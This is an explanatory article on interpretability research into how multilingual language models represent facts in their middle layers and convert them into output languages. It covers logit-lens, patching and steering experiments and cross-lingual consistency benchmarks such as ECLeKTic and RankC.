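# How the final layers of multilingual language models affect facts and cultural content across prompt languages

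## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to test it?

A multilingual language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text in many languages to predict how a text continues. People ask such models questions in Chinese, Spanish or Bengali as well as in English, and the answers do not always agree. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) examined one such disagreement. They asked LLaMA2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Partway through the computation, the model's internal state most resembled the English word "Ottawa", but its final answer was "Toronto", written in Chinese.

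On one reading of this case, the model retrieved the right fact in a form common to all its languages, then lost it when converting it into Chinese. If models generally work like this, their final layers not only translate but also affect which facts, cultural references and framings people get, depending on the prompt language (the language of the question) and the output language (the language of the answer). This is the claim to be tested. Testing it is harder than the Ottawa case suggests, because "most resembled" depends on a particular way of interpreting numbers that were never meant for people to read.

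### From a question to the next word

The model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). How text is split can affect a test's result. BLOOM, another open model, placed the Vinson Massif in South America when Wang and colleagues asked about it in Chinese. The mountain is in Antarctica, but the Chinese names of the two continents share their first token, so a test that checked only that token would have marked the answer correct.

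The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,560 numbers and the stack has 34 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron, works on one token position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, links the perceptron in particular with retrieving stored facts. This retrieval, called "recall", is the computation that gets the answer to a factual question out of the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

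Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any position is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It lets them study the final layers separately, because they can inspect the total after any layer and find out what the remaining layers add.

After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the total at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, Chinese and English tokens alike. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

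$$P(\text{next token}=v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},\qquad z=W_U h$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $W_U$ is the unembedding, $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary contained only three tokens, the Chinese names for Toronto, Ottawa and Montreal, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities would be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If a late layer added two points to Ottawa's score, Ottawa would become the most probable token.

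After softmax, the program still has to choose one token from the scores. This step is called sampling, and it happens outside the network. "Decoding" here means the computation that leads from an internal state to the scores, though many papers use the word for both steps. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always takes the top token, so the invented example gives Toronto every time. At temperature one, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and about one run in four gives Ottawa. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, used temperature zero for questions with fixed options and temperature one for short stories. If a difference between a Chinese and an English answer disappears when the two prompts are run a few more times, it came from sampling and is not evidence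 about the layers.

Once the program has picked a token, it appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

### Four instruments and their limits

Researchers can read the residual stream, or they can change it and observe the effect on the output. The Ottawa case comes from the logit lens, the simplest reading method. It applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer. If the top tokens are mostly English although the prompt was in Chinese, researchers call English the model's latent language.

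Training fits the unembedding only to the output of the last layer. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a different arrangement, so the lens can overstate or understate what they hold. For example, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gives certain tokens more probability than the final layer does, right up to the end of the network. If those tokens happened to be English in some model, its middle layers would look more English than they are. As a remedy, the paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer.

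The logit lens can also miss information that the model has, and the tuned lens does little to correct this. In one experiment in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), researchers added a vector to a Llama model's internal state to make it name a country's capital. The intervention reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the logit lens and the tuned lens each scored 0.056. So the absence of the right answer from a lens's output is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, uses the lens with suitable caution, applying it only to the last ten layers and not treating the readings as direct causal evidence.

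A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's recorded internal states to predict some property, such as the prompt language or the culture a question concerns. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the state contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can detect. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Later layers may ignore it, as Barez and colleagues point out, and the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property. They recommend training the same probe on random labels too, because if it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

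Information can be present in a model's layers without the model using it. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, compared Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences in Llama 3.2 1B by measuring how close each sentence's internal state was to the average for its language. The languages stayed separate throughout the network, and Martins and Dunn took this as initial evidence that the model uses language information even in its middle layers. But the measurement shows only that the information is present. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a case where information was present but changing it had no such effect: the late layers clearly distinguished between related output languages, yet interventions at the last token did not change the language of the output.

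Activation patching does test whether the model uses the information in an internal state. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the internal state at one layer and one token. Then she runs the Colosseum prompt and inserts the saved state at the same layer. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved state was enough to transfer the city. In their demonstration, a state from layer 20 produced this result, although the logit lens ranked "France" first at that position and "Paris" third.

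A patch moves everything in the saved state at once, so its effect may come from a part the researcher was not studying. Qian and Scherrer controlled for this in their translation experiments by also pasting in states from unrelated sentences. At the layers where a patch first switched gemma-3-4b's output into English, the unrelated states worked as well as the matching ones. The patch at that depth therefore carried a signal about language, with no sign of the sentence's content. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, since the information may sit at another token or in several places at once.

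To use a steering vector, a researcher adds a direction to the residual stream instead of replacing the state. The vector is usually the average internal state for prompts that show some behaviour minus the average for prompts that do not. Veselovsky and colleagues built such vectors to steer answers towards a particular culture. If adding the vector reliably changes the answers, the direction has a causal influence on them. This does not show that the model relies on the direction without steering, because the added vector may disturb several things at once or produce the result through an unusual mechanism. Barez and colleagues also call the method brittle because a vector that works for one model or task may fail on another.

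### Three statements in one

The claim about the final layers runs together three statements, each of which could be true while another is false:

- (a) In the middle layers, the model has a shared representation: an internal state that is nearly the same for the same content, whatever the prompt language.
- (b) The final layers are language-specific. They contain a conversion step, which turns the shared representation into tokens of the output language.
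- (c) The conversion step changes the content of answers, and not only their wording.

Statements (a) and (b) describe a shared process that ends in translation. If the translation were perfect, every language would get the same answer, and (c) would be false. Statements (a) and (b) also don't have to hold completely. Qian and Scherrer could move content between languages by patching, and *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that language-specific information in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct concentrates in the later layers. But the results of Martins and Dunn count against a strict division between layers that contain language-specific information and layers that don't, since a state can be mostly shared across languages and still contain some information about the language it came from.

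Statement (c) is contentious, and a list of questions with different answers in different languages is not enough to establish it. The content may already have diverged before the conversion step, for instance because recall failed for the Chinese prompt and succeeded for the English one. The differences may also be due to chance in sampling. And an English "Ottawa" in the logit lens could be a by-product that the model did not use to compute the Chinese answer.

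A convincing test has to leave the middle-layer state as it is, alter only what the late layers do with it, and check whether the content of the answer changes. It also has to measure how many of a model's inconsistencies the mechanism explains, since a mechanism found in a few examples might account for a tenth of them or for most of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures in the late step often produce wrong answers. On its own, the Ottawa example makes that plausible only for one prompt in a model of 7 billion parameters, trained on data that was 89.7% English.

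### When is a difference an error?

Whether even a proven change of content is a mistake depends on the question. Canada has only one capital, so if the model names different cities in two languages, at least one answer is wrong.

Researchers call the degree of agreement between languages cross-lingual consistency, which differs from accuracy. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 60% of questions right in each of two languages but fails on entirely different ones. That model is right in both languages on only a fifth of the questions. A model can also be perfectly consistent while giving the same wrong answer in both languages.

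Other questions have several right answers. Asked for a country that borders France, a model may correctly name Spain in one language and Germany in another. The choice of neighbour could still be interesting as a matter of framing, but a test that accepts only one will mark some correct answers wrong. Wang and colleagues left questions about shared borders out of their test set for this reason.

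Other questions have answers that properly depend on culture. Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and got "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, they got "green", the colour of most pumpkins there. Fitting an answer to the relevant culture is called cultural localisation. If the first answer was a mistake, the problem was too little variation between languages, which a high consistency score would have hidden.

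Researchers disagree about how far the prompt language should count as a sign of culture. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) observe that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Medical questions with the same answer everywhere, such as how a drug acts, are also closely related to questions whose answers depend on local guidelines. For example, to find patients at high risk of fracture from osteoporosis, the American guideline combines bone density with a tool of about ten variables, while the one for German-speaking countries uses a tool with about fifty variables besides bone density, sex and age.

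Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. The anthropologists favoured adapting, while the medical professionals and the language-technology researchers were split. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* takes a firmer position on everyday cultural topics, arguing that a model given the same description of the user should give the same answer in any language. By that standard, GPT-4o should say "green" to somebody in Japan who writes in English and "orange" to an American who writes in Japanese.

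## How often does a model give different facts in different languages?

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 questions about little-known facts, each with one right answer, in several languages. GPT-5's accuracy was only six points lower on the translated questions than on the originals. But their figures imply that GPT-5 was right in one language and wrong in the other for about a fifth of the pairs of original and translated questions. Some of that disagreement is due to chance and would appear even if the model answered the same question twice in one language.

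### Two measures of agreement

As an invented example, suppose a model answers ten questions in Spanish and in Korean and gets five right in each. Its accuracy is 50% in both languages. But only two of the questions it gets right in Spanish are ones it also gets right in Korean. It is right in at least one language on eight questions, and in both on two. The simplest measure of agreement divides these numbers:

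$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{questions right in both languages}}{\text{questions right in at least one}}=\frac{2}{8}=0.25$$

If the model had got the same five questions right in both languages, the overlap would be 100%. Jiang and colleagues measured this overlap in mBERT, an early multilingual model, in 2020. English and Dutch had the highest overlap of any pair of languages, at only 34%.

Overlap ignores agreement on wrong answers. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted to count it, because two languages that produce the same mistake may be drawing on the same stored information. Their measure, RankC, needs a fixed list of candidate answers for each question. The model's probabilities put the candidates in order, once for each language, and RankC compares the two orders:

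$$\text{RankC}=\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, and $P@j$ is the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two lists have in common. The weights $w_j$ make agreement at the top count most. With three candidates they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The final score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model ranks the candidates for Canada's capital as Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal in English and as Toronto, Ottawa, Montreal in Chinese. The first choices differ, so $P@1$ is 0. The top two cities are the same in both languages, as are the top three, so $P@2$ and $P@3$ are 1. These values give a RankC of 0.335. If the model put Toronto first in both languages and swapped only the other two cities, RankC would be 0.878, even though both answers would be wrong.

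Qi and colleagues applied RankC to three types of model, using 6,792 questions in 17 languages with about ten candidates each. BLOOM-3b, which has 3 billion parameters, had the lowest average, 25%. Two random orders of ten candidates would score about 16% on average, because the complete lists always contain the same candidates. In one case, the model correctly gave London as David Cameron's place of work in Russian, but gave Moscow in Ukrainian. Across the BLOOM models, a fivefold increase in size raised RankC by only about two points.

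These models are old and small, but researchers still use the measure, for instance in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Others object that it gives credit for shared mistakes. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead measures the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in the other language.

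### Facts documented in one language

Agreement between languages on a well-known fact is weak evidence that knowledge passes between them, because a model may have read that Ottawa is Canada's capital separately in English and Chinese. This limits what researchers can learn from large parallel collections of facts, such as the one in *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), built from 60,000 entries in the Wikidata database in 12 languages.

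In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model had probably been trained on in only one language. They selected Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages: English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

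Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added details that foreign readers would need, so that a Hebrew question about "Survivor" became one about the Israeli adaptation. The researchers then machine-translated the questions into the other 11 languages, and a second group of annotators checked the results. This left 384 questions, or 4,608 counting the translations.

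The language of the original article is the source language, and the others are target languages. Goldman and colleagues report two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which the model is right in both the source and the target language. The transfer score is the share of the questions the model got right in the source language that it also got right in the target language. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in the source language, and 45 of those right in the target language, its overall success is 45% and its transfer score is 75%. A model that gets very few questions right in the source language can still have a high transfer score.

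The design assumes that if a language's Wikipedia lacks an article, the fact is also rare in other text in that language, which will sometimes be false. Goldman and colleagues therefore built a second set from widely read articles missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias. Gemini 2.0 Pro again had the highest overall success rate, 36.7% compared with its 41.6% on the main set, and the open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were again far behind.

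### Scores of newer models

Piratla and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on ECLeKTic. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Right in source language (%) | Right in target language (%) | Right in both (%) | Right in only one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 50.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 51.3 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
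| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 18.4 |

GPT-5 mini has the smallest accuracy gap between languages and the lowest share of answers that are right in only one language, but mostly because it gets fewer facts right overall. Its overlap is 0.61, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5 and 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1.

Google Research's web page on the ECLeKTic benchmark lists a transfer score of 77.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, up from 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, including newer ones such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on ECLeKTic and two reasoning benchmarks.

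Larger models answer more factual questions correctly, but they don't necessarily transfer a larger share of that knowledge between languages. Bajpai and colleagues separate the two effects by asking each question ten times in each language, then fitting a line that predicts the success rate in the target languages from the rate in the source language. The slope is 1 if the rates are equal. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a slope of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.7. On ECLeKTic alone, OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B both had slopes of about 0.82, although the larger one answered 25.4% of the questions correctly in the target languages and the smaller one 18.0%. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tested open models on everyday knowledge, also found that several models with more than 20 billion parameters varied noticeably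 between languages.

The problem seems to be specific to recalling facts. The median slope rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on multiple-choice questions that call for academic knowledge and reasoning. Newer models showed no such progress on ECLeKTic.

Models score somewhat higher on MultiLoKo, a benchmark of locally relevant questions in 31 languages, than on ECLeKTic. Piratla and colleagues used MultiLoKo's English questions and their translations into the 30 other languages. GPT-5 answered correctly in both English and the other language in 65.2% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.1% and DeepSeek-R1 in 29.8%. The higher scores don't necessarily mean better transfer, because facts from the English-speaking world are probably easier to find in other languages than the facts in ECLeKTic.

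### Which languages do worst?

Models do worse on ECLeKTic when the source and target languages use different scripts. Across the 20 models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, the average slope was 0.79 for languages with the same script and 0.62 for languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference on the mathematics problems or the multiple-choice questions.

A shared script can matter more for transferring facts than a shared language family. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in ECLeKTic but uses the same alphabet, and Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts to and from Indonesian about as well as it did among those languages. The direction of transfer can matter too. The model transferred 78.6% of the facts it could recall from Hindi sources into other languages, but only 59.6% of the facts it could recall from sources in other languages into Hindi.

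Scores for single language pairs are much less reliable. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese to Japanese to 100% for German to Indonesian. But ECLeKTic has only 28 questions from Portuguese sources and 16 from German ones, so the Portuguese to Japanese score could come from 4 right answers out of 17.

### How much of the difference comes from the test?

A mistranslated question can make a model look inconsistent. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that automatic translation of benchmarks introduces errors, particularly in languages with less training data. ECLeKTic has some translation errors too, despite its human checks. Piratla and colleagues found that the Chinese version of a question about the "Rock Basement" festival called it "Rock Cellar". When they restored the name, the errors went away. Since only the target versions are translations, mistakes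 like this tend to make the gap look bigger than it is.

Translation errors probably don't explain most of the failures on ECLeKTic, though. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia text in the source language, its overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The score could hardly have risen so far if most of the translated questions had been unintelligible or the grader had often rejected right answers. The text may have helped the model guess what a badly translated question meant, so the test doesn't rule out smaller translation errors.

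Names in both answers and questions make it harder to compare languages. "Order of Santiago" and "ordre de Santiago" are the same answer, but a program that compares spellings would count them as different. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by converting every answer into a standard English form before comparing. Names in the questions are harder to handle. When Piratla and colleagues put the source-language spelling of names back into the translated questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. Some of that loss may come from odd transliterations in the test, and some from a real failure to recognise names in another script, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

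Free-form answers also need a grader, which is usually another language model. Piratla and colleagues checked their grader by hand and found that it made slightly more errors outside English. These errors affect the source languages as well as the target languages, because 345 of ECLeKTic's 384 questions have a source language other than English. A stricter check uses only the questions whose answer is a year, about a fifth of the set, because a simple program can grade them. In tests by Bajpai and colleagues, such a program marked 31.4% of these answers right in the source languages and 23.1% in the target languages. So the grader doesn't explain the whole gap, at least for years, though years are much easier to grade than names.

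Chance is the hardest problem to remove. A model that knows some facts imperfectly might answer each question correctly 70% of the time in both Hindi and Hebrew. If researchers ask once in each language, it will be right in both 49% of the time and right only in Hindi 21% of the time. Its transfer score will be 70%, as if 30% of the facts it knows in Hindi were missing in Hebrew, although it treats the two languages identically. Asking twice in Hindi would give the same score. Researchers therefore need to repeat the question in the same language as a control. Only disagreement beyond the level found in that control can be attributed to language.

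Chance probably explains some of the results in the table above. In 7.7% of cases, GPT-5 was right only in the target language, which is odd for facts documented mainly in the source language. Chance affects the slopes that Bajpai and colleagues measured less, because they come from ten answers per question. The imaginary model would score about 0.96 on average, close to the ideal value of 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.79 for shared scripts and 0.62 for different ones.

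*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) directly compared agreement within and between languages on mathematics problems. It took 32 answers per question in each language from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and found more agreement within a language than between languages. For factual questions, Piratla and colleagues argue that most of the gap between languages arises because the model's answers vary more in the target language, while its most likely answer usually stays the same.

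## Do languages share a representation in the middle layers?

When GPT-5 answers an ECLeKTic question correctly in the source language, it usually answers it correctly in another language too. A shared representation in the middle layers (statement (a) of the claim) would explain this, while it would be hard to explain if the model stored its knowledge separately for each language.

The first evidence for a shared representation came from the logit lens, and in most of the models researchers examined, the representation looked English. It may really be English, or it may belong to no language and only look English through the lens.

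### English words in the middle of the network

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for English in the middle layers of Llama 2 when neither the question nor the answer was in English. They needed prompts whose next token was obvious and belonged to only one language, which ruled out tokens like "an" that are common in English, French and German. They found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English translations.

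In the translation task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) without one. In the repetition task, the model only had to copy a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it had to fill in the missing word in a sentence, such as the word for something people often give as a gift and can find in gardens. The researchers applied the logit lens after every layer and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. They repeated the tests with German, French and Russian.

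They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. If a middle state resembled "flower" and the final output was the Chinese word, the tuned lens would learn to turn one into the other, and the readings would no longer show any English.

When Llama 2 70B translated into Chinese, the readings changed twice on the way through its 80 layers:

| Layers | Leading language | Entropy | Token energy |
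|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | none | about 14 bits | about 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | about 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | low | rises to about 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probabilities. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and an even spread over all of them would give about 15 bits, so the readings from the first half of the network are close to noise. In the middle phase, the lens puts most of its probability on a few tokens and gives the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one.

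Token energy measures how much of the internal state has anything to do with the vocabulary:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\text{average of }\cos^2(h,u_v)\text{ over all tokens }v}{\text{average of }\cos^2(u_v,u_w)\text{ over all pairs of tokens }v,w}$$

Here $h$ is the internal state and $u_v$ is the unembedding row for token $v$. At 100%, the state would line up with the vocabulary as closely as a typical token's own vector does. At 20%, much of the state points in directions that barely affect the scores. The logit lens does not show the information in those directions, though later layers can still use it.

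For this reason, Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts, rather than concluding that the model translates the question into English and works on it there. They also suggest that the concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because Llama 2 was trained on so much English. On this account, the last phase turns the concept into a word of the output language and drops information that the next token doesn't need.

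The model's vocabulary may explain part of the English phase. In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, whereas in the other languages the English word still came first. All the Chinese words in the test had a single token, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian did. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is smaller when the model has a token for the whole word.

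The pattern also appears in ordinary text, which is a harder test than single words. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the lens's probability for the next Chinese token with its probability for that token's English translation. The English token was more probable between layers 17 and 31. Arithmetic showed a trace of the effect. When the model had to complete a sum written in digits, English number words scored about as high as the digits until around layer 25.

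The latent language depends on the training data. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, Wu and colleagues saw the reverse of the Llama pattern. English text produced Chinese tokens in the middle layers and English tokens only near the end. BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, had no clear latent language, and its middle layers mostly produced symbols with no obvious meaning.

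### Which words appear in English first?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models each write 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the logit-lens readings. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun) appeared in English first, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not.

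Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. Sometimes the English word appeared well in advance. In a Dutch sentence about growing vegetables, "growing" was in the readings several tokens before Llama wrote the Dutch verb "kweken". Schut and colleagues separately counted words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, because they are ambiguous.

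In Gemma-2-27B, 71% of Mandarin words appeared in English first, compared with 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Training data probably explains part of the difference, since Aya was trained on 23 languages and Gemma officially on one. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models depend more on English because they have less room for separate representations. But Aya had the lowest share with half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B, so size can't be the main cause.

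### Do later layers use what the languages share?

The evidence so far consists of readings, and the later layers might not use what the lens picks up. A comparison that doesn't involve the vocabulary is more informative. Wu and colleagues took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured how similar the internal states were for each pair, using mismatched sentences as a baseline. Translations were more similar than the baseline, most clearly in the middle layers, even in BLOOM, where the lens had found no latent language. So languages can share a representation that isn't recognisably English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) adds that shared representations form even without English or any other dominant language in the training data.

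Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether models use the shared state. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Then they copied the internal state at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any layer up to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. Between layers 12 and 16, it answered "limone", Italian for lemon. From about layer 17, it answered "libro", Italian for book. The state at the last token therefore carried the output language some layers before it carried the concept.

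This result fits two accounts of translation. The model may represent the concept of a book independently of any language and need only one conversion routine for each output language. Or it may represent a German "book" and a Spanish "book" differently and need a routine for every pair of languages.

The accounts make different predictions about an average over languages. Suppose the state for "book" in language $\ell_i$ is the sum of a concept part $z_{\text{BOOK}}$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$. Averaging over $k$ languages then leaves the concept part untouched:

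$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{BOOK}}+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_{\text{BOOK}}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}$$

If the concept can't be separated from its language, the average should be an incoherent mixture that no routine specific to one language pair can process.

Dumas and colleagues used five prompts to translate the word for "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They averaged the model's internal states at the word's last token and pasted the average over the word for "lemon" in a French-to-Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model assigned a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", even higher than when they pasted in the state from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages.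 They compare this to a majority vote, in which combining languages corrects errors from individual ones. The result was the same in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

One weakness is that Chinese was both the language of the answer and one of the five input languages, so the average contained a trace of the word the model had to produce. Dumas and colleagues avoided this in a follow-up experiment, in which they pasted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition of a word. Llama 2 7B wrote English definitions from averages that included no English prompt. By an automatic measure of similarity, these matched dictionary definitions about as well as, or better than, those it wrote for the English word itself.

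Patching gives stronger evidence here than the logit lens. In the translation experiment, the model's own later layers produced the right Chinese word from the averaged state, so they must be able to use what the languages have in common.

Translating a word is a different task from recalling a fact. Schut and colleagues came closer to factual recall with prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and their German, Dutch and French translations. They mixed the internal states for the same fact in two languages in varying proportions and let the model continue. Its accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in the two languages, which suggests that the states for one fact also have a common part. However, the order in which the concept and the output language enter the state may differ from translation. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues, who studied factual questions,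 found the concept entering first. The layer numbers from translation prompts may therefore not apply to questions like the one about Ottawa. Even with a common part, recall can still fail in one language.

### Evidence from commercial models

In 2025, Anthropic published a similar result for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced its features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could link to a concept. In each language, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then turned into a word in that language. This test also used a simple word, but it traced a chain of steps rather than a single concept, and it studied a commercial model.

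Anthropic also found that larger models share more of this circuitry between languages. Schut and colleagues instead interpret their results as support for the idea that larger models have room for more language-specific representations. Anthropic looked for features that are active in several languages, whereas Schut and colleagues counted English words in logit-lens readings from four models that differed in training data as well as size. Anthropic's finding is more direct evidence about the effect of size, because a model can share a great deal between languages without the shared content appearing as English words in the logit lens.

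*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens and applies it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens measures how a small change to the state at a given layer affects the scores of the current and later tokens, averaged over a thousand texts. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for differences between layers. When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, the readings included words the model never wrote, such as "thoughts" and "halfway". In the last few layers, the next token of the answer replaced these words.

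The sequence resembles the one in Llama 2, with unreadable early layers followed by concepts and then output. That makes it more plausible that the final layers of current commercial models also have a distinct role. But the counting example involves only one prompt language, so it can't show whether a French and a Chinese prompt lead to the same concepts. The finding may also have little to do with factual recall. According to Anthropic's summary, the concepts found with this lens are not involved in recalling simple facts or speaking fluently, and Claude still conversed normally when the researchers blocked those concepts.

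### Is the shared representation English?

The unembedding could make a neutral state look English. Suppose an internal state consisted of only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the state represents a flower, and the second represents language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The state (4, 0) then represents a flower in no language.

Suppose the unembedding vector is (1, −0.5) for the English word "flower" and (0.6, 0.8) for the Chinese word. The model scores each word by multiplying the numbers in its vector by the matching numbers in the state, (4, 0), and adding the products. "Flower" gets 4 and the Chinese word gets 2.4. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "flower" a probability of 83%, although the state contains nothing English. "Flower" scores higher because training has tied the English word more closely to the concept. If the final layers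 then add (0, 3) to the state, the scores become 2.5 and 4.8, and the Chinese word gets a probability of 91%.

A state that does lean towards English, such as (4, −2), would also rank "flower" first, with a probability of 98.5%. So the logit lens alone can't distinguish a neutral representation from an English one. Baichuan-2's Chinese middle layers don't resolve this either, since a dominant training language could shape the representation itself or only the unembedding.

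Dumas and colleagues' experiment, which averages over languages, shows that the languages share something, but not whether it is a neutral space. If the German, Dutch and Russian prompts all led to an English-like state for "book", the average of those states would also be an English-like "book", and the model could still translate it well.

Schut and colleagues use steering to argue that the representation is centred on English. They built steering vectors for 72 words, such as "animal", from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Each vector was meant to make the model use the word in a sentence in a specified language, and they counted an attempt as successful if the word appeared and the text remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors built from the language the model was writing in. They reason that vectors from all five languages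 would work about equally well if the representation were neutral. They also report that when they mixed the states for a fact in two languages, the models tended to answer in English.

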